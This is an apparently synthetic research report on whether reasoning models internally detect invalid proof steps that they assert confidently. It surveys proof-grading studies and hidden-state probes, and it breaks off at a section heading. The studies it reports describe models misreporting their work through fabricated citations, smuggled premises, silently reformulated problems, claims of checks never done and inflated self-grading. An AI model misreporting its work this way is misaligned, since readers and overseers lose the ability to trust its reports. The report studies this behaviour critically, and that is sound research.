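# Do reasoning models know when their proof steps are wrong? Internal signals compared with what the models assert

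## What is being compared, and what would count as bluffing?

Reasoning models are language models that developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. When asked for a mathematical proof, they usually produce an argument that looks complete, but some of these arguments contain a step that does not follow from the earlier ones. The model often introduces that step with the same wording it uses for valid steps, such as "it follows that". Researchers have found that the numbers a model computes as it writes often carry information about whether its answer is right. When a model asserts a wrong proof step, does anything in its internal computation indicate that the step is wrong?

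Bluffing here means presenting a step or proof as established when it isn't, without stating any doubt, whether or not the model knows this. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students must write full proofs. Expert graders gave even the best model only about 30% of the marks, yet the models almost always claimed success. Those models are old now, and Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad later in 2025. But the pattern reappears on harder problems. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes proofs that are "fluently wrong", whose errors lie in a few unjustified claims that the rest of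 the argument depends on. Its audit of eight proofs traced every failure to "premise smuggling", roughly the use of an assumption that nobody has established.

### Proofs in prose and proofs that a program checks

A natural-language proof is a mathematical argument written in ordinary prose and symbols, and no program checks its steps. Its writer leaves out routine algebra and elementary deductions to keep it readable. To use a formal checker such as Lean, the writer states the theorem and the argument in a strict programming language, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from stated rules.

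*Mathematical reasoning and the computer* (2025) describes a model arguing confidently that a number of the form "ten times a product of primes, plus seven" must have a prime factor ending in 7. This is false, since 10 × 17 + 7 = 177, whose prime factors are 3 and 59, neither of which ends in 7. The claim reads smoothly in English, but Lean would reject a proof that relied on it.

Lean alone cannot establish that a prose proof is correct. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FaithSieve* that Lean verifies only the formal statement it is given, and a translation from English may drop an assumption or reverse an implication. Verifying the overall result also does not verify the individual steps. If a proof argues from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, a machine-checked proof that *a* implies *c* leaves both steps unchecked.

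What, then, makes a prose step valid? Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, offers a definition. Let *a* be the statement the step concludes. The step is valid if

Γ ∪ Σ ⊢ *a*, using the background rules *T*,

where Γ holds the statements already in force at that point in the proof, Σ holds results from the outside literature, and *T* holds trivial facts and rules of logic. This is workable but not airtight. Sun's automated checker refused an expert-approved proof because the argument took a certain subgroup to be linear, which specialists in the area assume by convention and the general definition does not guarantee. Anyone who labels steps in prose proofs as valid or invalid will meet cases like this, and a probe can be no cleaner than the labels behind it.

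### Validity, correctness and recoverability

Suppose a user asks a model to find the sum of the first *n* odd numbers and prove the result. The model computes 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², then writes, "Therefore the sum is always *n*²." The conclusion is true, but the step is invalid because three cases do not prove the formula for every *n*. To complete the proof, the model would need to add that the next odd number is 2*n* + 1 and that *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so if the formula holds for *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1.

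The same inference would support the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime. For *n* = 1, 2 and 3, the values are 43, 47 and 53, all prime. The claim holds for every *n* from 0 to 39 but fails at *n* = 40, where 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41². A model that generalized from three cases would have the same grounds for both claims, although only one is true.

Models do this in real proofs. In one olympiad problem from the set that Petrov and colleagues used, the task is to prove that any polynomial with a certain property has a nonreal root. Google's Flash-Thinking model chose one polynomial, with roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, derived a contradiction from it, and concluded that every polynomial with the property must have a nonreal root. That conclusion is true, since it is the statement students were asked to prove, but the model's argument covered only one polynomial.

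Studies of internal signals measure three different properties, and much confusion comes from treating one as another:

- Step validity is whether a step follows from the premises and the steps before it, whatever the truth of its conclusion.
- Answer correctness is whether a final or intermediate answer matches the true one, however the model reached it.
- Recoverability is whether the model can still reach a correct answer if it continues from a given point in its reasoning.

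The odd-number argument fails on validity but passes on correctness, a combination that is not rare. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and, by its own scoring rule, found flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of their correct answers. The tasks were school mathematics and general question answering, so the rate does not carry over to proofs, but a proof can also reach a correct result through flawed reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset that pairs invalid steps with correct answers, so a model that only solves the problem and compares answers will miss the flaw.

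Recoverability takes more work to measure. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning at a chosen point and let the model continue from there several times. The fraction of continuations that end in a correct answer is their estimate of the chance of success from that point. They treat an attempt as lost from the point where this estimate stays at or below 0.1. In their example, a sign error spoils a sound approach, and the chance of success drops from high to near zero.

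Validity and recoverability fail together in that example, but either can fail without the other. The odd-number step is invalid but doesn't reduce recoverability, because the answer is already right. Conversely, more than half of the wrong attempts that Subhnil and colleagues collected from two Qwen3 models were unrecoverable before the model had written anything, because the problem was too hard for the model. *Safe* (2025), which checks individual steps with automated theorem provers, also distinguishes judging whether a step holds from predicting whether it can still lead to the correct answer.

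### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises each list using the text before it. A hidden state is the list that one layer computes for one token. People can't interpret these lists by reading them, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts a property such as correctness. Keller and Eisenmann compare probing to decoding brain scans, except that a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time, while every number a model computes is available exactly.

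In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict from a model's hidden states whether its intermediate answers were correct. They cut each reasoning chain into chunks that contain an intermediate answer, labelled each chunk by whether that answer matched the true one, and gave the network the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token. The test measures answer correctness on mathematics problems with short answers and on multiple-choice logic. The researchers did not label the inferences between those answers, so a high score gives little direct evidence about the steps of a proof.

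An internal signal is information about correctness or validity that a probe can read from a model's hidden states. Saying that a model "registers" a fault means that such information is present. AUROC and calibration measure how good a probe is. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, such as a correct answer above an incorrect one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the answers that a calibrated probe scores at 0.8 are correct. A probe can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every score from a well-calibrated probe ruins its calibration but doesn't change its AUROC.

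Researchers also need a text baseline, which is a predictor that is given only the written text or its surface features. If it performs as well as the probe, the hidden states have added no information beyond what is available in the text.

### Crossing the signal with the assertion

A faulty step falls into one of six categories, depending on whether the model's hidden states carry a sign of the fault and on what the model writes.

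| | Asserts the step confidently | Hedges | Withdraws the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault registered | Knowing misreport if the signal was available to shape the wording; indifference if the wording did not depend on it | Disclosed doubt | Correction |
| Fault not registered | Ignorance if the model assessed the step and got it wrong; indifference if no assessment affected the wording | Doubt from another source, such as blanket caution | Retreat for another reason, such as a long calculation |

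Only the first column contains bluffing. In knowing misreport, the model represents the step as wrong or unproved and asserts it anyway. In indifference, the assertion does not depend on whether the step is right, so it can occur in either row. A single proof will rarely show which kind of bluffing occurred, so one would have to compare runs. If a model admits the gap when prompted to be candid but hides it when told to produce a finished proof, it had information about the gap that it could have used. If it writes the same "therefore" regardless of the step or the prompt, indifference is the better description.

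*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports replies from 14 models that help illustrate the cells, though they concern mechanics problems and written text, not proofs and hidden states. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push but not pull. The mechanics imply that the beam's left end lifts, but the problem gives a gauge reading of downward movement. GPT-6-Astra named the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Sonnet 5 mistakenly took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the reading without checking it, and its reply doesn't reveal whether it was ignorant of the contradiction or indifferent to it. Elsewhere in the study, gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 sound problems and 10 flawed ones without registering a fault in any of them, each time citing the difficulty of computing by hand.

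Fable 5.1's reply is harder to classify. It noted that the reading was inconsistent, solved a corrected version of the problem, and still gave the status "solved". Eleven of the twelve flawed problems that three recent models failed to reject ended this way. Software that collects only the status receives a confident assertion and misses the flaw noted in the full reply. The same difficulty arises with proofs when a doubt appears in the reasoning chain but not in the final write-up, so any count of bluffs depends on which text is treated as the assertion.

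*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on factual questions about scientists. For one Claude configuration, about 61% of the errors came on questions where the model gave both of the underlying facts correctly when asked for them separately. A model that misses a flaw in its proof may therefore have the knowledge to spot it but fail to use it. Finding the flaw when a user asks about it afterwards does not show that the model had noticed it while writing.

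### The thesis and what it needs

This report examines the claim that bluffing in proofs consists partly of models knowingly misreporting their errors. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest version of this claim, concluding that models detect their own errors and conceal them. The models it tested gave wrong solutions an average stated confidence of 4.55 out of 5, against 4.87 for correct ones, while a probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.95 in the best-studied model. But the labels record whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right, and most of the models were not reasoning models. The claim about steps in proofs has yet to be shown, and showing it requires four things.

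1. The signal must be about validity. A probe that tracks answers would pass the odd-number step, and one that tracks recoverability could flag a perfectly sound step in a problem the model cannot finish. The conclusion may even be true. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes to be false, and they note that such a statement can be objectively true. In the odd-number proof the formula is true; the false part is "therefore".

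2. The signal must be present in the very cases the model asserts. A good overall AUROC does not guarantee this. Imagine 100 invalid steps, of which the model withdraws 60 and asserts 40. A probe that ranks the 60 perfectly against valid steps and is no better than a coin toss on the 40 has an AUROC of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and it detects nothing where the bluffing happens. Signal and assertion do come apart in some settings: *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could still read the answers to short logic problems from a 9-billion-parameter model whose outputs were biased. Those were supplied logic items, not steps in the model's own proofs.

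3. The signal must be the model's own. A probe is a separate classifier with its own training, and it may pick up the length of a solution or the difficulty of a problem, or work out for itself something the model never computed in usable form.

4. The signal must have been able to shape what the model wrote. The usual test is causal patching, in which researchers replace hidden states from one run with those from another and see whether the output changes. Yuan and colleagues tried this and other interventions, failed to improve the reasoning, and called the signal "diagnostic, not causal". The failure is not decisive, since some of their patches wrecked the output altogether, and a broken model reveals little about what its intact version could use. But if the signal has no route to the wording, even an excellent probe is as compatible with indifference as with knowing misreport.

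## Do models admit a failed proof, or recognise its flaws when asked?

Researchers can gather some evidence about bluffing without access to hidden states. They can check whether a model admits failure in its proof, and they can show the model its own step in a new conversation and ask whether the step is valid. A model that almost never admits failure but reliably finds its own errors when asked would seem to have withheld what it knew about them. There is strong evidence that models rarely admit failure, at least for models from 2025, but results on whether they find their own errors vary with the model and the wording of the question.

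### How often models admit failure

Petrov and colleagues tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model attempted each problem four times, for a total of 264 attempts, and was prompted to give a comprehensive and detailed proof. Four graders with experience of national olympiad teams or selection rounds marked the write-ups on the contest's seven-point scale, two graders to a problem, without seeing the models' reasoning chains. The models generally claimed success, but seven of them averaged 2 points or fewer out of 42. Petrov and colleagues mention two exceptions, both attempts at the second problem by OpenAI's o3, in which the model wrote that it could not produce a rigorous solution.

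In a larger study, *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs of 1,010 competition problems from six models. Thirteen judges, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' selection, marked each proof correct or incorrect and explained why. A second judge also marked about a tenth of the proofs, and the two verdicts agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, two judges agree with probability (1 − *p*)² + *p*², so *p* is about 5%, which is low enough for a count of this kind.

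The judges accepted 43% of the proofs. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, the researchers found 114 (under 7%) in which the model explicitly said that it could not solve the problem. Of these, 109 came from o3, but even o3 was more likely to submit a wrong proof than to admit it could not solve the problem.

This count includes only admissions that give up on the whole problem, so it misses a proof that flags one lemma as unproved. A model that gives up often is also not necessarily careful in the proofs it does submit. The model that gave up most often, o3, lost almost 30% of its final-answer accuracy on a set of problems with known answers when a valid proof was also required, while Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro lost only 8%.

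Both studies tested 2025 models with prompts that asked for full proofs, so a model that presented a failed attempt as a proof was also doing what the prompt requested. This makes a low rate of admissions weaker evidence of concealment. The missing admissions are still a problem for readers, who get the same confident write-up whether the model was concealing a failure or following the prompt.

### Research-level proofs in 2026

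Comparable counts for 2026 models are scarce. The best material comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (2026) posed the first ten, most of them lemmas from larger works, and says the set is too small to be called a benchmark. One of the problem authors, writing in Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, says that Gemini and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro solved two of the ten in the team's own tests. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* reports that when the models failed, they did not say that they didn't know.

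That paper sorts the failures into four kinds, working from the post-mortems that the problem authors wrote:

- Citation fabrication: the model cites a paper or lemma that does not exist. On a question in algebraic topology, several runs attributed invented lemmas to real mathematicians.
- Premise smuggling: the model asserts a substantial claim as if it were background knowledge.
- Silent reformulation: the model solves an easier problem and presents the result as a solution to the original. On one question, some runs replaced the polynomials in the statement with a simpler family.
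- Compatibility gap: each local step is right, but the model never checks that the pieces fit together. One proof smoothed a surface near every corner without checking that the smoothed patches agreed where they overlapped.

Premise smuggling comes closest to bluffing in the sense used here. One question asked whether a certain probability measure in physics and a shifted copy of it are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero. The correct answer is no. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that the measure is equivalent to a simpler, better understood one and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". It then validly deduced the wrong answer from that claim. The claim is false in three dimensions, the case the question asked about, and the answer depends on it.

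Searching for confident wording catches some of these steps but misses others. The paper searched the eight proofs it had audited, all by Gemini 2.5 Flash, for phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument", then asked a second model whether each flagged claim was substantial and unsupported. All five claims that the second model confirmed were real faults, but they came from only four of the proofs, and all eight contain a smuggled premise. The search missed cases in which the model applied a real theorem outside its conditions without comment. Eight proofs from a model below the frontier can't establish a rate, but they show why counting confident phrases will undercount bluffs.

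*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) had better grading than the first batch. It gave ten problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems whose code calls public models. At least two specialist referees graded each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced it, and seven of the problems received a passing solution from at least one system. The fortieth solution was missing because of a technical fault, so no system chose to leave a problem blank, even the one on which none of them made substantial progress. However, the rules called for ten solutions from each system, and the referees' four grades, from "essentially flawless" to rejection, do not record whether a system admitted a gap in a rejected solution.

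The referees repeatedly complained that solutions treated routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" and sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the result. *QED* (2026), which presents a multi-agent system for proving open problems, likewise reports that models often recognise what needs proving but then just write "clearly, X holds".

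The models' proofs lose detail just where the difficulty begins. This pattern is about equally consistent with models knowingly misreporting their proofs and with models not noticing the gaps. A model can identify the crux of a proof without noticing that it has failed to prove it. If it has no argument for a step, it has nothing detailed to write there, whether or not it has noticed the gap.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in First Proof's third batch, an incorrect solution could score below zero, while a blank submission or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness. A system that can tell when its proof has failed could therefore avoid a negative score by saying so. If it submits a wrong proof anyway, that is stronger evidence that it didn't know the proof was wrong than it would be under rules that gave no benefit for admitting failure.

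In Lean, a writer can admit a gap in a formal proof by putting the keyword "sorry" in place of the missing argument. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus often used this keyword or its equivalent on difficult proofs, while GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely did and submitted attempts that failed. Models therefore differ in how readily they admit a gap, even when doing so takes one word. The paper adds that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash make an attempt "no matter their confidence", but its error counts don't measure confidence, only that the models made an attempt. The difference between these models may not carry over to prose, where a bad step can pass, because Lean's checker rejects bad steps.

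### Illogical steps behind correct answers

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) searched for what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts, which are steps that use clearly illogical reasoning to reach the answer without acknowledging it anywhere in the response. They looked at responses with correct answers, because a wrong proof of a wrong answer could be an ordinary mistake throughout. Their problems came from PutnamBench, a collection drawn from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates.

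The procedure had five stages:

1. They selected problems whose answers are hard to guess, which left 215 of 326. Yes/no questions, for example, dropped out.
2. They ran six models on these problems and discarded every response with a wrong final answer.
3. A language model split each remaining response into steps and marked the critical ones, on which the stated argument for the answer depends.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running as a reasoning model, answered eight yes/no questions about individual steps.
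5. One of the researchers reviewed by hand every response with a step whose eight answers fitted the pattern of a shortcut.

A shortcut gets a yes to three of the questions: whether the final answer uses the step, whether the deduction is obviously invalid, and whether the step makes the answer easier to reach. It gets a no to the other five: whether the model later switches to another approach, takes the step back, or acknowledges the fault, whether the remaining steps would form a valid argument on their own, and whether the step is just a reasonable simplification. The procedure tests the validity of steps in solutions whose final answers are all correct, much as the proof about odd numbers did in the previous section.

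One problem asks for all positive integers *n* for which some positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ*.

The answer is *n* = 1 only. A solution for *n* = 1 is easy to find, since *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and *c* = 3 give 6 + 6 = 12. For *n* = 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running without extended reasoning, tried one case, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, got 2 + 12 = 14 = 4 × 3.5, and noted that this does not work. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it found no solutions for any *n* ≥ 2.

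There is a short proof, none of which appears in Claude's response. Suppose *n* ≥ 3. The terms 2*aⁿ* and 4*cⁿ* are even, so 3*bⁿ* is even and *b* must be even. Then 3*bⁿ* is divisible by 8, so *a* must be even, and then *c* must be too. Halving all three numbers gives a smaller solution, but positive integers can't be halved forever. For *n* = 2, a similar argument works with divisibility by 3.

The phrase about careful examination is the most striking part of the example, because it describes work that doesn't appear in the response, and the model had no separate reasoning chain where it could have done that work. An invalid "therefore", by comparison, can be an honest mathematical error. Still, a model can produce the phrase just because solutions of this sort usually contain it, which would be indifference to whether it is true rather than knowing misreport.

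Reasoning models did this less often. These are the shortcuts that survived manual review, as a share of each model's correct responses:

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 13 cases, 18.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking: 5 cases, 4.4% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3 cases, 3.7% | R1: 2 cases, 1.2% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 72B: 10 cases, 8.7% | QwQ 32B: 1 case, 2.4% |

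The totals behind the Alibaba rates seem to be swapped. The reported 8.7% for Qwen 72B is ten cases out of 115, and the 2.4% for QwQ is one case out of 41, but the paper credits the 115 correct answers to QwQ and the 41 to Qwen 72B. Correcting the totals would change the rates to about 24% for Qwen 72B and 1% for QwQ, which would widen the gap. Only the Anthropic pair has confidence intervals that do not overlap. When the researchers replaced the judge with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged many more responses, 24 of 69 for the ordinary version of Claude and 26 of 114 for the reasoning version. The difference between ordinary and reasoning models remained, but the rates evidently depend on which model is the judge.

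Reasoning models can also give flawed proofs. When asked for the rank of a matrix, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had to show that a large block of the matrix has a non-zero determinant. It argued that the block is not all zeros and that a 2 × 2 piece of it has a non-zero determinant. These facts are not enough, because a block made of such a 2 × 2 piece surrounded by zeros satisfies both and has determinant 0. The model's final answer was still correct.

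The shortcuts also recur on the same problems. Arcuschin's team took the 13 problems on which the ordinary version of Claude had a confirmed shortcut and generated two new responses to each. Of these 26 responses, 17 (65%) contained a shortcut, which the paper compares with the baseline of 18.8%. The comparison is uneven because the baseline, unlike the 65%, covers only responses with correct answers. Of the 13 new responses that reached the correct answer, five (38%) contained a shortcut, which is about double the baseline but based on very small numbers. The recurrence suggests that certain problems reliably elicit shortcuts, but a problem that the model cannot solve properly would do so whether or not the model could tell it was taking one.

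### Does later recognition mean that the model knew?

Arcuschin and colleagues had each model judge its own responses in a fresh conversation to test whether it was aware of the fault. The ordinary version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 of its responses with confirmed shortcuts, and R1 flagged one in both of its responses. Among the weaker models, Qwen 72B flagged 3 of 10, V3 flagged 1 of 3, and QwQ missed its only case. They conclude that the strongest models "are aware that they are making logic errors".

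Claude flagged 53 of its 69 correct responses, including all 13 in which the main procedure had confirmed a shortcut. Because it also flagged 40 unconfirmed responses, catching all 13 is weak evidence that it can tell flawed responses from sound ones. The figures for individual steps are more persuasive. Claude flagged about 8% of all its steps, including 17 of the 21 confirmed shortcuts. Some of the unconfirmed flags may also be real faults that the first judge missed. In a separate run on problems from the 2024 contest, where Claude judged its own work from the start, manual review upheld 14 of its 17 flags.

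So Claude can recognise many of its own bad steps. But the sample is biased towards conspicuous ones, because a closely related model had already caught each of them. Claude was also inconsistent. Its reasoning version, the judge in the main procedure, flagged only 6 of the 10 confirmed bad steps in its own responses.

The prompt in this experiment gave Claude strong hints. It said that the researchers were looking for highly misleading steps, and it supplied the correct final answer. As an example of an invalid deduction, it gave "concluding from a small number of cases" that all cases have been considered, which is exactly what Claude had done with 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ*. The prompt also said that most steps would not be misleading, and Claude did not flag most of them. But because Claude had been given a description of the flaw, recognising it does not show that Claude was aware of it when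 writing the step.

Claude 3.7 gave nearly the opposite result when it was asked to grade proofs. Petrov and colleagues had three models grade the olympiad proofs, and gave each grader the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer. Claude 3.7 awarded its own proofs an average of 18.4 points out of 42, where human graders had awarded 1.5. OpenAI's o3-mini awarded its own proofs 19.5, about 22 times as many as the humans' 0.9. The two experiments used different problems, and partial credit is harder to assign than a yes or no. Even so, if we take Claude's flags in the first experiment as proof that it knew its steps were bad, we should also take its marks in the second as proof that it thought similar work was fairly good. More likely, neither directly reflects what the model registered while writing.

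### How well models judge proofs in general

Some models most likely fail to admit flaws in their proofs because they don't recognise them. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), seven evaluators examined five models' solutions to 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best model, from DeepSeek, produced fully correct solutions to 3.8% of them. On problems with a definite final answer, it got 63% of the answers right, but none of those came with a correct solution. The faults included "proof by example", circular reasoning and invented facts. When asked to tell correct solutions from fallacious ones, models failed in nearly all cases, which suggests that they weren't knowingly concealing such faults in their own proofs.

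Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are much better judges. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time in a single pass, close to the 90.4% agreement between human judges. Only 36% of these proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 64%. GPT-4.1 scored below that, at 61.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet only a little above it, at 70.6%. Giving the judges the official solution made little difference, so their errors apparently didn't come from being unable to solve the problems.

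Dekoninck and colleagues compared four models as judges of each other's proofs and their own, and three were least accurate on their own: Gemini-2.5-Pro at 79.4%, o4-mini at 81.3% and o3 at 76.9%. The differences are modest, and these accuracies don't separate wrongly accepted proofs from wrongly rejected ones. But the direction fits the idea that whatever leads a model into an error also keeps it from detecting the error afterwards. A model that had known about the fault all along should, if anything, have been more accurate on its own proofs.

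The hardest test uses 21 research-level proofs written by AI systems, which Sun assembled from First Proof's first batch. Experts had accepted 11 and rejected 10. A verdict on a flawed proof counted as correct only if the verifier also located a faulty step. When GPT-5.4 was asked to judge each proof as a whole, it correctly rejected an average of 7.67 of the 10 flawed proofs over three trials and accepted an average of 8.33 of the 11 valid ones.

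Sun then built a verifier that checks one deduction at a time against the previous section's definition of a valid step. For each step, it must write a fuller derivation of the same conclusion, and the step passes only if each outside theorem has a proof or a precise source. To reject a step, the verifier must identify a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and then recheck it. If it can neither pass nor fault a step after repeated attempts, it rejects the proof. The verifier caught all 10 flawed proofs but accepted only 8 of the 11 valid ones. In one case it objected that a condition in the problem allowed zeros on a matrix's diagonal, though specialists take for granted that there are none.

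A simpler version, which read the proof sentence by sentence without those requirements, caught 9 flawed proofs and accepted 9 valid ones. Both methods got 18 of 21 right, so the strict rules changed which errors the verifier made but not how many. The set is small, public and from a single author. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" rather than whether the proof was correct, but Sun suspects that it had seen the material before.

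Overly strict judges can score well on test sets made up mostly of flawed proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a grading test from the second batch's refereed solutions, with 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones, so a judge that rejected all of them would be right 81% of the time. Using a model in place of a referee also risks accepting flawed proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that its system passed all ten second-batch problems, but nine of those passes rest on a model verifier, and GPT-5.4 accepted more than 20% of Sun's flawed proofs when it judged each proof as a whole.

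Experts can also miss flaws in a proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at all ten first-batch problems and warned that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt OpenAI had been confident in turned out to be incorrect. If people looking for a flaw can miss it, a model could easily write one without noticing.

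In Sun's results, some flawed proofs passed when GPT-5.4 read them whole and failed only when a verifier had to spell out each step. A model writing a proof may also skip spelling out each step, so it may be unaware of such flaws.

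## How is correctness read from hidden states?

Probes read the hidden states that a model computed while writing its proof. They give more direct evidence of what the model registered at the time than asking it afterwards, which can't settle the question. Researchers have built probes in several ways, and most distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance. But nearly all are trained on labels for answers, so their scores don't measure how well they detect invalid proof steps. The one study below that labelled steps in natural-language proofs found a much weaker signal there than in short-answer problems.

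### Building a probe

Zhang and colleagues studied six open reasoning models, whose hidden states anyone can inspect. DeepSeek made five of them by training Llama and Qwen models on reasoning chains from its larger model R1. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder American contest) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic questions).

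Their probe reads the last-layer hidden state at the end of each chunk of reasoning and predicts whether the chunk's intermediate answer is right. A new chunk starts at any paragraph that contains a cue such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". They gave the chunks and the true answer to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which picked out any intermediate answer in each chunk and judged whether it was right. They merged each chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.

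Suppose a model multiplying 17 by 24 writes "340 + 58 = 398", and then "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 408." The cue "Wait" splits this into two chunks. The first gets the label 0 (wrong answer) and the second gets the label 1 (correct answer).

If *e* is the hidden state, the classifier computes

*p* = σ(ReLU(*e*W₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂).

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that *p* can serve as the probability that the answer is right. The training minimises a weighted cross-entropy,

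L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [*w*α *y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)],

where N is the number of answers and *y*ᵢ is the label of the *i*th one. If the probe scores a wrong answer at 0.9, that answer adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the sum. A score of 0.1 would have added only about 0.1.

The factor *w* is the number of wrong answers in the training data divided by the number of right ones. About 77% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers on MATH were right, so *w* is about 0.3. With α = 1, the right and wrong answers would carry equal total weight. The researchers tuned α along with other settings and chose α = 2 for this probe, so the right answers carry twice the total weight of the wrong ones.

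They tried many settings for each model and dataset, ranked the resulting probes by accuracy on held-out training data, and kept the smallest of the ten best. In 15 of the 24 cases, this probe had no middle layer, so its score depended only on a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. A probe this simple can compute little on its own, which is some evidence that the hidden state already carried information about correctness.

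### How good are the scores?

For the 8B Llama model, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. Probes on larger models generally did better, and the one on the 32B Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on AIME. But that score is based on 104 answers to 25 problems. The researchers discarded runs that exceeded a length limit, which removed five of the contest's 30 problems, probably including some of the hardest.

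To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by predicted probability and averaged the gap between each group's predicted probability and its share of correct answers. A calibration error of 0.05 means the probabilities were off by about 5 percentage points on average.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
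| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as AUROC above 0.7 and calibration error below 0.1, but their tables contain exceptions to both, including an AUROC of 0.67 on KnowLogic and calibration errors of up to 0.14 on AIME.

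A well-calibrated probe can also miss most errors. QwQ-32B's probe on GSM8K had a calibration error of only 0.03. It recognised 99% of the right answers, but its published scores imply that it caught only about 4% of the wrong ones. About 83% of the answers were right, so a probe that gave every answer a 0.83 probability of being right would have been perfectly calibrated without telling right answers from wrong ones. Its mean squared error would have been 0.14, close to the real probe's 0.13.

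Accuracy can mislead in the same way. The 8B Llama model's probe judged about 85% of the AIME answers correctly. But its precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the model's answers were correct, so calling every answer wrong would have scored about 88%. For a study of bluffing, the share of wrong answers caught matters most. On MATH, the same arithmetic implies that the probe caught roughly 60% of the wrong answers and wrongly rejected 12% of the right ones.

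### Moving to other problems

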